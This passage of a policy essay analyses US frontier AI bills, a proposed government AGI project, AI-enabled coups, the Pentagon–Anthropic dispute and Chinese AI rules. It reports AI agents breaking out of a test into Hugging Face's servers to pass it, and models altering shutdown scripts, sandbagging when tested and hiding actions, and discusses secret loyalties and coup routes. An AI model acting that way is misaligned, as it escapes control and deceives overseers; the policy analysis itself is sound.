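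A company could ask the secretary to reconsider within 48 hours, but the order would remain in force in the meantime. If the secretary did not answer within five days, the request would fail. The company could also go to a federal appeals court. Ordinary violations would cost up to $2 million a day, and defying an order up to $20 million a day. At $20 million a day, a company that only just met the revenue threshold would lose a year's revenue from the technology in 25 days.

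Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates thinks policymakers should require monitoring instead of an off switch. Giella (2026), in *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress*, quotes him saying that AI systems do not yet "autonomously grab computers and can't be shut down." But OpenAI's agents had taken over a cluster of research computers in July, although the company stopped them once it understood what was happening. Gates is right that monitoring was the bigger failure in that case, because an off switch is useless until somebody knows to use it. The incident is a good argument for requiring both monitoring and an off switch.

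### Would it have covered the Hugging Face breach?

The bill might not have applied to the breach that prompted it. It covers only incidents that happen "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing." Red-teaming means trying to make a system misbehave to find its flaws. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a structured test because they were trying to pass it, so OpenAI could argue that the whole episode was part of the test.

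The government could answer that Hugging Face's servers were not part of the test. The bill's definition of red-teaming would support that answer, because it covers only tests in a controlled environment, and OpenAI had lost control of this one. But the bill does not define "other structured testing," so a court might accept OpenAI's argument.

Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes another problem: the bill covers systems a company offers to others. OpenAI never planned to release the research model that carried out most of the break-in. If the revenue threshold applies to each model separately, an unreleased model can never meet it. If it applies to all of a company's expensive AI systems together, OpenAI's commercial products would bring its research models under the law. Congress should settle which reading applies before passing the bill, because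 developers often use their newest models internally for months.

The deadline for reporting would also have depended on what "aware" means. On 20 July, OpenAI linked the attack to its agents, so a report would have been due on 4 August, two weeks after the company told the public. But in late May, its staff had seen agents reaching the internet. If the deadline had run from that sighting, the report would have been due by about mid-June, weeks before the break-in.

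Lawmakers have a sensible reason to exclude tests. Developers need to provoke bad behavior to study it, and they would do less of this if the government could order a shutdown each time they succeeded. But most of the known incidents happened during tests, and a broad exclusion would leave them out. Congress could instead exclude only behavior that stays inside the test environment, and state that the law covers unreleased models.

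### The FRONTIER Act

The *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925), a 2026 U.S. House bill, would create a more complete system of regulation. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it on the same day as the Kill Switch Act. Larger developers would have more duties.

| Developer | Threshold | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | Publish a report with each new model; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
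| Large frontier | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending in three years | Publish and follow a safety framework; pay for a yearly audit; report on the risks of internal use, usually every three months |
| Very large frontier | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending in three years | Give a licensed verifier continuing access and have it report at least every six months |

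The yearly audit checks only whether a company has followed its own framework, so a weak framework could pass. The licensed verifier must judge whether the framework and the company's other precautions are good enough. Verifiers must be independent of the AI industry, and they send their reports to the government and the company at the same time. A verifier can lose its license if a model it has checked turns out to be inadequately protected, unless it had found the fault and the company ignored its advice. Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, prefers licensed verifiers to technical standards written into law, because verifiers can change their methods as models change.

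The bill calls precautions adequate if a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account the size and probability of each. It does not say whether a lead over China counts as a benefit. An official who believes the winner of the race takes everything could use this definition to accept a very large risk.

The FRONTIER Act handles the Hugging Face case better than the Kill Switch Act. It lists loss of control of a frontier model as a reportable incident, even if it happens during a test and no one is injured. If the research model was above the computing threshold, OpenAI would have had to report the attack by 23 July. The deadline would have been earlier if the warnings in May and June had already given the company good reason to believe it had lost control.

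The bill would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk," including loss of control inside a laboratory. The secretary could issue a provisional order without a full investigation, and it would last up to 45 days. During that time the company could demand a hearing, in which the secretary would have to justify the order. A final order would last 90 days, and the secretary could renew it after finding again that the danger remains. Breaking an order would cost up to $10 million a day, and deliberate violators could go to prison for up to ten years.

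These orders would be the only way for the federal government, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. If the government cited such a risk for a decision like June's export controls on Anthropic's models, the company could challenge it in court. A president who wanted to punish a company could still claim a different reason.

An order would also depend on one political appointee, the secretary. A verifier that finds an imminent catastrophic risk must tell the secretary within 72 hours, but the secretary can decline to act. The secretary also appoints, and can overrule, the under secretary for AI security that the bill creates. Rickover and his successors had more independence from the officials who wanted ships quickly.

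Most of the system would start slowly. The government would have 180 days to write the main rules, and companies would have a year to publish frameworks and complete their first audits. The largest developers would not need a verifier until a year after the government licensed the first one able to take them on. If the bill became law in January 2027 and officials met every deadline on the last day, continuing verification might not begin until the middle of 2028. The emergency power has no such delay, so it may be the most useful part of the bill if AI is progressing as fast as METR's assessment suggests.

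### The fight over state laws

The FRONTIER Act as introduced includes a preemption clause, which would displace state laws on the same subjects and prevent states from making their own. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as the kind of law the clause targets.

Republicans had already tried something much broader, a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, but the Senate voted 99–1 in July 2025 to remove it from a budget bill, as Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* recounts. In December 2025 Trump signed Executive Order 14365, directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatening to withhold some federal broadband money from states that had them. The order could not repeal those laws, and Lieu's office replied that only Congress could create a national framework that overrides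 them.

Obernolte and Trahan's draft Great American AI Act would have blocked state laws on model development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three year preemption of state laws* (2026). Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project objected in Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* that the draft "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling." In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called it the best federal framework anyone had proposed, but thought its preemption would make it do more harm than good.

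Supporters want to spare developers fifty different sets of rules. This concern is reasonable for future laws, since Democrats won full control of six more state governments in November and some may write their own AI laws, but it is weaker for the three existing state laws. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls these "substantially harmonized" and says they amount to a national standard in practice. A company could mostly satisfy all three by reporting incidents within 72 hours and hiring an auditor.

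During a race, state laws are also useful because governors and state attorneys general have less responsibility for beating China. California's lawsuit against OpenAI is one example. The FRONTIER Act might not have prevented that lawsuit, because it leaves general laws in place. The bill would also let state attorneys general receive incident reports and sue companies that broke the federal rules. But if the US attorney general sued over the same violation, the state's case would have to wait.

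The bill also has a practical flaw. Its preemption clause would take effect immediately, but companies would have a year to write the new federal frameworks. For much of that year, large developers could be subject to neither the state rules on frameworks and audits nor the federal ones.

Trahan has since changed her position. On 19 November she published an outline of a new version of the bill that would override only weaker state laws, creating "a federal floor." According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), it would also require more incident reporting, as well as disclosures and audits for AI systems that help build their successors. Obernolte had not agreed to it, and Trahan may go ahead without him. Doing so would make the bill stronger but could lose it Republican votes, which it will probably need.

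### Congress after the election

In the elections of 3 November 2026, Democrats won at least 259 of the 435 House seats and 56 of the 100 in the Senate. They take control in January. Before the election, Trump said he would become "Mr. Veto" if Republicans lost their majority.

A Senate bill normally needs 60 votes to overcome a filibuster, so Democrats voting together would need four Republicans. Overriding a veto takes 67 senators and 290 representatives, so they would need 11 Republican senators and up to 31 Republican representatives. That is difficult but conceivable, since Republicans led by Josh Hawley, John Kennedy and Marsha Blackburn have pushed for action on AI in the Senate, and almost every senator rejected the moratorium on state laws. But opposing a ban on state laws is easier than voting to override the president's veto of a federal AI bill. In September the Senate blocked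 Kennedy's bill to require a shutdown mechanism.

Democrats also disagree about what to pass. Lieu, who joins the party's House leadership in January, is drafting a bill on testing and audits. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new agency exists. Committee leaders have been lobbying against a special AI committee that might take over some of their work.

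Voters appear to favor regulation. Wiblin cites a finding that four in five Americans, including almost 80% of Republicans, want the government to keep AI safety rules even if they slow development. He also reports that 67% think AI is advancing too quickly and 2% too slowly. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) reports an exit poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their choice for Congress.

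These figures don't show that voters would support every bill. The exit poll combined AI with data centers, which many people dislike for their effect on electricity bills and local land. Voters also passed more than 40 measures restricting data centers on the same day. And someone who accepts slower development might change their mind after hearing that a particular law would let China take the lead. Still, the polls make it hard to argue that the public is demanding fast AI development.

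Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, expects the threat of a veto to favor light regulation, and welcomes this. Wiblin fears that any bill able to survive a veto would be too weak. He suggests adding smaller measures, such as funding for CAISSI, to laws Congress must pass every year. He also thinks Congress may not be able to override a veto until another frightening incident occurs. Waiting for an incident would be an uncomfortable strategy for preventing a catastrophe, but there is little downside to having a good bill ready beforehand.

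Lieu wanted Congress to pass the Kill Switch Act before the current session ends on 3 January, but in late November it was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. The annual defense bill had better prospects. In early December, lawmakers were considering whether to add stricter controls on AI chip sales to China to that bill, and both Mike Johnson and the incoming Democratic speaker, Hakeem Jeffries, supported the idea. One proposal would permanently ban China from buying the most advanced chips or using them remotely. The ban could lengthen the American lead and so make a domestic safety rule less of a disadvantage in the race, but it would not make American models safer.

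### What the laws would cost the lead

The existing state laws and the FRONTIER Act do not require a developer to wait for approval before releasing a model. Companies can publish the required safety report on the day of the release, and auditors can work while training continues. Many developers already publish safety frameworks and model reports, so much of their extra work is filing reports, answering auditors' questions and keeping their published promises.

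Neither side has offered a good estimate of the financial cost, but a rough one is possible. Anthropic expects to invest about $200 million a year in developing outside evaluation. A company that only just qualified as "very large" under the FRONTIER Act would spend an average of about $3.3 billion a year on AI development. Even if it had to match Anthropic's investment, that would be about 6% of its development spending. Skilled staff may be harder to find than money, because the people who can answer an auditor's questions are often the ones building the next model.

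The best evidence so far comes from California, where SB 53 has applied to Anthropic and OpenAI since January 2026. Both companies' models kept improving quickly that year, and METR's assessment suggests that Anthropic sped up. Nobody knows how fast the companies would have moved without the law, so it may still have slowed them. But their progress is hard to reconcile with the broad claim that regulating AI development will make the United States lose its lead.

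Obernolte and Trahan both say their bill can protect the public without holding back American innovation (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). This is plausible for the reports and audits but less so for the emergency orders. A provisional order followed by one final order could stop work on a model for 135 days, slightly longer than a four-month lead. Other American companies could continue, so the country might lose less time than the company. Finishing the model sooner would also have little value if the secretary was right about the danger.

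Opponents of the bills rely mainly on predictions about China, and the government's conduct weakens their case. By May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers, according to records that Lau and colleagues describe. None had shipped by then, and Nvidia says it has since halted shipments of the main chip involved. But it is difficult to see why the government was willing to let China buy that much computing power if the American lead is too fragile for a yearly audit.

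Opponents would have a stronger case against a law that limited the pace of development. Sanders and Casar's proposal would do this by pausing advanced work until the new agency existed, which could easily use up four months. But Gan's simulations suggest that an early pause spent on safety research reduces the danger far more than audits do.

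## A government-run AI project and who would check it

The bills before Congress would leave AI development to private companies, under closer supervision. Some people who worry about losing the race want the government to build the most advanced AI itself. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" artificial general intelligence (AGI) (quoted in Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*). AGI is AI that can do almost any mental task at least as well as people can.

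### The case for a single project

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had made a fuller argument that June in his essay *Situational Awareness*. He wrote that superintelligence would bring a military advantage "perhaps comparable only with nuclear weapons," and he expected the government to take charge of its development. He doubted that companies could keep their models from foreign spies. He also thought a comfortable lead would give the United States time to get safety right. A country with a two-year lead, unlike one with a two-month lead, can stop for six months to fix a problem and still be ahead.

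The risk of espionage is a strong argument for a government-run project. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) cites a RAND study which found that companies may need the government's help to stop a determined state from stealing their models. Such a theft would erase much of the lead that was supposed to give the country time to be cautious.

A single project would also end the contest between American companies, which causes much of the danger in Gan's model. The project could set one threshold for pausing, with no risk that a less careful American company would ignore it. The government might not need to nationalize any companies. Under the Defense Production Act, it could try to make companies accept its contracts and to direct chips to the project, which would leave outsiders too little computing power to train a frontier model. Lawyers disagree about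 whether a president could do this without Congress.

*Early US policy priorities for AGI*, Marsh's guest post for the AI Futures Project, describes a strategy called "burn the lead," in which the government builds a lead of at least a year and then uses that time to have AI systems do safety research. Getting that lead would be difficult, since Epoch AI's rough measure of the current one is about four months. The project would have to start by going faster or sabotaging its rivals, and its leaders would then have to slow down just when they were furthest ahead.

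### Seven safety features

Hastings-Woodhouse interviewed experts on AI safety and governance and proposed seven features that would make a government-run AI project less dangerous. She takes no position on whether the government should run one.

In a hurried project, engineers may notice a danger that their superiors never hear about. One proposal would require engineers to report to their superiors every few months, after each set increase in computing power, and whenever a model showed a listed dangerous ability. For emergencies, it includes a version of CRITIC, the system American agencies have used since 1959 to send urgent warnings to the president. In its first year, CRITIC cut the delay from nine and a half hours to less than an hour. An engineer who objected to a decision could take the dispute to a panel of experts outside the chain of command, and could stay anonymous by having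 someone else present the case.

Hastings-Woodhouse's pause protocols address the reluctance to stop expensive work. Any member of the technical staff could halt a training run through one designated contact, who would not interact with the model, in case it had learned to manipulate people. The employee might have an hour to justify the halt, and longer pauses would need approval from more senior people. She compares this to Toyota's factories, where any worker can stop the production line. A saboteur could abuse this power, so she also offers a weaker version in which employees request a pause and reviewers decide quickly.

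Other stops would be automatic. The engineers would have to present a safety case to a board before training, after the first stage of training, before using a model internally and before giving it access to new systems. Work would continue only if a supermajority accepted the case. In May 2026, OpenAI's staff saw agents reaching the internet and training went on. That seems less likely to have happened if someone had first needed to prove that the tests were safe.

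Most of this depends on the board. Congress would give it binding power over the largest training runs and the internal use of new models, and its members would be civilians who understand catastrophic risks from AI. One model is the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, though it can only make recommendations. The president appoints its five members and the Senate confirms them, with at most three from one party. In 1945, a panel of four Manhattan Project physicists advised the committee on atomic policy, but they were not full members and nobody had to follow their advice either.

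To stop the board from becoming too powerful, Hastings-Woodhouse would let it judge only whether a model is technically safe. She admits that the line is blurry, because a member who fears China may accept a weaker safety case. The president, who wants to win the race, would also choose the members. Rickover's successors serve eight-year terms that neither the Navy secretary nor the energy secretary can cut short alone. If board members lacked similar protection, the president might remove them after their first unwelcome vote.

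Two internal teams would give the board independent information. Auditors, perhaps under a special inspector general, would check whether people followed the safety rules and look for dangers the rules had missed. A separate team would estimate the chance of catastrophe at each checkpoint but take no part in deciding whether to continue, because anyone who wants to go ahead has a motive to underestimate the risk. The separation would remove that bias, but the estimates could still be far off because nobody has a reliable method for making them.

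Fear of the rival could distort the project's decisions too. Several Manhattan Project scientists later believed that wrong estimates of German and Soviet progress had made their work less cautious. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes that a separate office track China's progress, because the people building AI could use an exaggerated threat to justify going faster. The office would also plan for crises such as a stolen model, a threat of war or a coup attempt by project insiders. If the board ordered a long pause, the plan would be to tell China, ideally with evidence of the danger, and to propose a treaty.

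Officials may keep racing because they cannot check whether China has stopped. A verification project, perhaps at Sandia, would look for a way to check. Inspectors can measure how far a plant has enriched uranium, but a forbidden computation leaves no such trace in a data center. Controls built into the chips might solve this, and supporters of one design think they could have a convincing prototype in about 18 months. Rival states have worked together on verification before, when American and Soviet scientists jointly tested ways of detecting nuclear explosions in 1988.

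The last feature is a plan for automated research. If AI made development 30 times as fast, people might need to spend at least 30 times as many hours checking it. The project would therefore set a maximum speed-up and, with the board's approval, decide which powers to withhold from AI systems. The maximum speed-up would probably be the hardest limit to keep, since automated research is the quickest way to extend a lead.

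Hastings-Woodhouse concedes that nobody can yet write a full safety case for systems much more advanced than today's. A project that followed her rules would have to wait for scientific breakthroughs, and she thinks it should be prepared to. A program "dedicated to racing" probably could not accept that delay.

### Seven ways to fail

Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, think the project would be too dangerous to attempt. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that favors an international halt to frontier AI development. They list seven ways the project could fail, roughly in the order they would arise:

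1. The lead is too small, and China overtakes the United States.
2. Dangerous abilities spread to terrorists or hostile states.
3. Rivals threaten war or sabotage to stop the project.
4. Progress stalls because the project runs out of computing power or the methods stop working.
5. The AI systems pursue goals their makers did not intend, and people lose control.
6. The systems work but do not give the United States a decisive advantage, for example because rivals can still retaliate with nuclear weapons.
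7. Government itself fails, either because someone uses the AI to seize power or because fear of this prevents anyone from using it.

To succeed, the project must avoid all seven failures. If it had a 90% chance of avoiding each one, and the chances were independent, it would have only about a 48% chance of avoiding them all. Some failures would be much worse than others. If progress stalled, for example, taxpayers would lose a lot of money but nobody would be in danger.

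Barnett and Scher also compare the project with three other paths.

| Path | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lasting bad regime or values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| International halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US national project | High | Low | High | High |
| Private development with light regulation | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| States deter each other by threatening sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

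They rate the risk of misuse as low because a single secure project could keep powerful models away from terrorists and careless companies. But they count an authoritarian seizure of power separately, in the last column, where they rate the project's risk as high. If a seizure of power by officials also counts as misuse, a national project trades a lower risk of misuse by terrorists and companies for a higher risk of misuse by officials.

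The ratings are judgments, and people who think loss of control is unlikely will disagree with the first column. Even on these ratings, a national project has some advantages over private development. Barnett and Scher note that the government could halt one project more easily than several companies, and that if the project found its own plan too dangerous, it could switch to building the technology needed to enforce a halt.

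### Do the reasons for racing defeat themselves?

Supporters of a national project believe that superintelligence would give the first country to build it a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this. Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that if both beliefs are true, racing is extremely dangerous.

A system that could disarm China's nuclear forces would threaten the survival of the Chinese state, so China would have reason to attack American data centers before the system was finished. The United States could avoid an attack if China did not understand the danger, but then there would be no race to win. It could try to keep the project secret, but one this large would be hard to hide. China might also hold back because it expected to win, but then the race would be so close that neither side had time for caution. China could keep up by stealing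 the research, but preventing the theft would give it more reason to attack.

A decisive advantage also makes losing control more likely and more harmful. To stay well ahead of every rival, a system would probably have to improve very quickly, leaving little time to develop new ways of controlling it. Losing control of a system that could defeat any army would also be worse than losing control of a weaker one.

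Rendall and colleagues are less sure that China would attack. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and it is hard to imagine a nuclear power going to war over research that still looks harmless. They think an attack would become more likely once a rival's AI was clearly improving itself rapidly. This weakens Katzke and Futerman's first argument as it applies to the early years of a project, but not to the final months.

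Katzke and Futerman conclude that the two countries face a trust dilemma, in which each prefers to hold back if the other does. In their example, each country gets a payoff of 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets nothing. With these payoffs, a country should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one in nine chance that its rival will too. This result depends on valuing shared restraint five times as much as winning alone. Someone who shares Trump's view that the winner takes everything would choose very different numbers.

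Distrust can lead a country to build superintelligence despite the danger. Suppose the United States sees a 10% chance that it would lose control of a superintelligence it built, but a 20% chance that China will build one if the United States does not. If it considers those two outcomes equally bad, it will go ahead. A treaty that lowered the chance of China building one to below 10% would change that decision, even if both countries remained just as self-interested.

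Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, also argue from national self-interest. They start with a game in which racing is the best choice whatever the rival does. Each country gets 3 if both hold back and 2 if both race. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. They then lower the value of a mutual race to 1 because of the risk of catastrophe. They lower the value of racing alone to 3 because the winner may not be able to dominate the loser, who could steal its models, sabotage its work or follow closely behind.

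Racing alone now earns no more than shared restraint. But with these payoffs, racing is never worse than holding back, and if the rival races, it earns 1 instead of 0. The argument therefore depends on two further claims, that cooperation brings benefits of its own and that holding back makes a rival less likely to race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum defend both. They take no position on what a country should do if its rival is certain to race, a case they consider unrealistic. A supporter of the project would say this case matters most.

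The account of how racing affects domestic institutions is more persuasive than the numbers. Legislatures need time to debate, and the public needs to know what it is debating, but a race shortens that time and rewards secrecy. Much safety research tests whether a model is dangerous, and the results are of little use to a project that can't risk stopping.

### A national race or a negotiated slowdown

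Marsh compares four plans. In Plan A, the United States and China agree to slow down and check on each other. Plan B is the national race, a government project in which the leading country uses up its lead. In Plan C, a fairly careful company leads the race, and in Plan D, the leading company does not worry about losing control. He thinks Plan A is by far the most likely to avoid a catastrophe. He ranks Plan B next, ahead of leaving the race to companies, because he expects at least one unsupervised company to rush ahead. These are Marsh's own views, although he writes that most of the AI Futures Project's staff tentatively agree.

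His main objection to Plan B is that it has no good ending. The United States could use its advantage to impose its will on China, or hand control to AI systems it does not fully trust. China could see either coming and risk a war to prevent it. The two countries could make a deal later, but by then there would be many more chips to track and less trust between them.

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project published a full version of Plan A. The plan would delay superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). AI could still bring enormous change before then. 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* (2026) describes a scenario in which only 8% of Americans have paid work by the mid-2030s. The plan depends on regulating AI jointly with China. In the scenario, the American government realizes it has no control over AI as long as the race continues,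 according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, by a blogger who helped write the plan.

Marsh also recommends work that Congress could start alone. A small joint committee would handle classified information, question company leaders under subpoena and have its own expert staff, much as the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy did. The government would build a register of AI chips and develop equipment that lets a data center run approved models but not train new ones. These steps would be useful with or without a treaty, and they would let Congress see what a national project was doing if one were ever created.

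### When the state is the danger

A government that wants to do something terrible usually needs many people to help. Soldiers have to obey, officials sign papers and technicians keep the systems running. Any of them can refuse, leak or work slowly, and coups have failed because enough of them did. Advanced AI could do much of this work, so a leader who controlled it would need fewer people and have less to fear from anyone who refused.

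Supporters of a national project want to defend democracy against a Chinese victory, but Katzke and Futerman argue that a system powerful enough to defeat China's army would also give the few people who controlled it a decisive advantage over everyone else in the United States. Secrecy would make this worse, and Marsh points out that leaders in a race can defend it by claiming that they need exclusive access for strategic reasons and that openness would slow the country down.

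*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar for the research group Forethought, examines this danger and describes three routes to a coup. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that openly obey only that leader. Someone who helps build the systems could give them a secret loyalty that appears only later. Or a small group could keep the best models for itself and use them to plan a takeover that nobody else could match.

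Under the proposed safeguards, developers and governments would agree on rules against using AI to seize power, and would build systems that follow the law and refuse to help with a coup. Independent experts would search models for secret loyalties. No single person or small group would have sole access to the most capable systems, so that other parts of government could use them to check the executive. These safeguards would be hard to combine with a secret race, because each lets more people see the project or obstruct it.

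Hastings-Woodhouse leaves the concentration of power mostly outside the scope of her proposal. Her plan for responding to an internal coup relies on an emergency shutdown or the military, which might work against rebellious staff but not against a president who commands both the project and the army. Marsh is less worried about the state. He considers the United States fairly resistant to coups and thinks much of the danger comes from company leaders acting in secret. He may be right about today's institutions, but they resist coups partly because a coup needs many people to cooperate, and AI could make that cooperation unnecessary.

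### The Pentagon and Anthropic

A dispute in early 2026 tested whether a company or a court can restrain the state's use of AI. MeriTalk reports that Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. Both uses would replace people who might refuse an order. The company had some bargaining power because it was then the only AI firm cleared for confidential military use, according to DW (2026).

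The Pentagon wanted access to Anthropic's AI for "all lawful uses." According to S&P Global's *Judge signals skepticism of Anthropic blacklisting by Pentagon*, the Pentagon said that a private company could not dictate how the government used the company's tools in a national security emergency. This argument is serious because voters can remove a president but not Anthropic's executives, and a company with a veto over military operations would have a worrying amount of power. But a promise to stay within the law protects people only as far as the law does, and much of American surveillance law predates AI that can sort through millions of people's data.

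The government did far more than find another supplier. On 27 February Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, according to PPC Land's *Judge blocks Pentagon from blacklisting Anthropic over AI safety stance* (2026). The Pentagon then labeled the company a supply chain risk, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth blacklisted it from the defense industry. Anthropic said the government ban could cost it billions of dollars in revenue.

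The company sued, and on 26 March Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, temporarily blocked all three measures (Chambers, *The Department's War with Anthropic*, 2026). She found that the record strongly suggested the government's stated reasons were "pretextual" and its real motive was "unlawful retaliation" (quoted in Breaking Defense, 2026). She also rejected the "Orwellian notion" that the government could brand an American company a potential saboteur for disagreeing with it (Washington Examiner, *Judge blocks Pentagon's punitive measures against 'supply chain risk' Anthropic*, 2026).

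Lin's order was preliminary. She put it on hold for seven days so that the government could appeal, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Wins Court Order Pausing Trump Ban on AI Tool* (2026). Breaking Defense reported that the Pentagon's chief technology officer maintained that the ban still stood.

The court did well to rule within a month of Trump's order and to question a claim about national security. But the judge said that the government could choose not to use Anthropic's products. Her order protected the company from punishment but did not prohibit mass surveillance or autonomous weapons, so the Pentagon could still look for a supplier with fewer objections. If AI companies compete for military contracts, one company's refusal will achieve little unless the others refuse too.

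The government also had other ways to pressure Anthropic, such as June's export controls, which Financial Express linked to the same dispute. Other companies could reasonably conclude that disagreeing with the Pentagon would harm them even if they won in court.

Hegseth's department could easily end up running a national AI project. In his January 2026 strategy for military AI, he told the department to accept that moving too slowly was a greater risk than imperfect alignment. The Atomic Energy Commission struggled to both promote and regulate nuclear technology. A project under Hegseth would begin with speed already ranked above alignment, so a safety board would have to overrule the officials in charge.

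A government-run project would have no private company, such as Anthropic, that could refuse the government's demands. The developers would work for the state, so contract disputes would become internal disagreements, which secrecy laws could keep from the public. An engineer could still resign, but could not withhold the model or easily sue over its use. Congress could restore some of this outside check by giving people outside the executive branch access to the project and the right to challenge it in court. It would have to do so before the project began, because a president who already controlled the system would have little reason to sign such a law.

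## How China governs its own AI developers

No American law can prevent a catastrophe that starts in a Chinese data center. In Gan's simulations, most of the danger that remains after American companies slow down comes from the foreign rival. China has had binding AI rules for years, and its regulator can keep a chatbot off the market. But most of those rules concern what AI services tell the public, and they barely address the dangers that worry Amodei.

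### Rules for public services

The main regulator is the Cyberspace Administration of China, which is also the office of a Communist Party commission under President Xi Jinping. Its 2023 measures on generative AI apply to companies that offer services to the public in mainland China. If a service could influence public opinion, the company must carry out a security assessment and register its algorithm. Services must uphold "core socialist values" and must not encourage people to overthrow the state. Mint (2026) describes the result as censorship that makes chatbots echo the party's positions. The measures also prohibit discrimination and protect personal information.

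In 2024 a national standards committee specified how to do the assessment. A company needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks, most of which concern politics, discrimination, business conduct and personal rights. At least 90% of the answers it samples must be acceptable. A 90% pass rate may be tolerable for insults, but it would be far too low for instructions on making a pathogen.

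Since September 2025, companies have also had to label AI-generated content to limit fraud and rumors. They must put a hidden label in the file and add a visible one where people might be misled. The July 2026 rules cover services that imitate a human personality and form emotional ties with users. In its December 2025 draft, the regulator wanted companies to step in when a user talked about suicide and to remind people to take a break after two hours.

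These rules protect users and the party's control of information. The 2023 measures would not require a developer to register a research model like the one that broke into Hugging Face, as long as the developer kept it from the public. The regulator could still use its power to refuse registration to guard against other dangers if it tested for them.

A policy from May 2026 comes closer to addressing loss of control. According to The Standard's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, three agencies told developers of AI agents to improve how they detect, block and recover from improper behavior, and said users should keep the final decision. China has also begun drafting a mandatory safety standard for agents, which Brian Tse of the research group Concordia AI says would be the first in the world.

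| Measure | Force | What it mainly controls |
|---|---|---|
| Generative AI measures, 2023 | Binding | Political content, discrimination, personal data |
| Labelling rules, 2025 | Binding | Fraud and rumors |
| Rules on human-like services, 2026 | Binding | Emotional dependence and harm to users |
| Agent policy, 2026 | Government policy, with a mandatory standard in preparation | Agents that act improperly |
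| AI Safety Governance Framework, 2024–2026 | Recommendations | All of these, plus systems that escape human control |

### The AI Safety Governance Framework

National Technical Committee 260, China's cybersecurity standards body, has issued a new version of the AI Safety Governance Framework every year since 2024. The 2025 version, quoted by Mint, describes loss of control as a future possibility. AI might suddenly become far more intelligent, acquire resources, copy itself, become self-aware and end up "competing with humanity for control."

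A year later, National Technical Committee 260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), released on 14 September, described some of the danger as already present. It lists behavior that the industry has reported. Some models kept working after users told them to shut down, and altered or disabled the shutdown script. Others noticed they were being tested and deliberately performed worse or hid what they had done. Some broke out of their test environment and into real systems to improve their scores. The committee names no company, but the last example fits the attack on Hugging Face. In the preface, the committee also writes that AI has begun to show signs of improving itself at an accelerating pace, and that people may be unable to foresee or control where this leads.

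The committee's proposed response is more cautious than its description of the risks. It gives equal weight to development and safety but calls innovation the "first priority" (第一要务). On catastrophic risk, its opening principles call for studying guidelines that everyone could agree on. It also lists foreign export controls among the safety risks, because they can cut off the supply of chips and software. Talks with American officials about runaway AI could therefore also cover chip sales as a safety issue.

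A company that ignores the Framework breaks no law. Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) reports that the committee wrote it with research institutes and companies under the regulator's guidance, and ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026) describes its safeguards as recommendations. For now, the Framework is better evidence that Chinese officials understand the danger than that they can prevent it. But the committee's 2024 document on chatbots was not a law either, and companies came to treat it as the practical test for registration. The regulator could give parts of the Framework the same role, and may start with the mandatory standard for agents.

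### What Chinese developers test and publish

Chinese developers have published less about catastrophic risks than their American rivals. METR counted twelve developers with a frontier safety policy, and none of them is Chinese, although Z.AI, then called Zhipu, promised at an international summit in Seoul in 2024 to publish one.

Some Chinese developers publish safety tests. In a 2025 paper in *Nature*, DeepSeek rated the safety of its R1 model as moderate, about the same as that of an OpenAI model from May 2024, and as better when the company's separate filter was running. But DeepSeek also published the model's weights, so anyone can download them and run the model without the filter.

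Open weights have advantages for safety too. Outsiders can examine the model without asking the developer. After the July attack, Hugging Face used a Z.AI model to analyze the intrusion because more tightly restricted American models were less useful. But a developer cannot take the weights back after releasing them. The Framework acknowledges that users can strip out an open model's safeguards and that no update can repair every copy.

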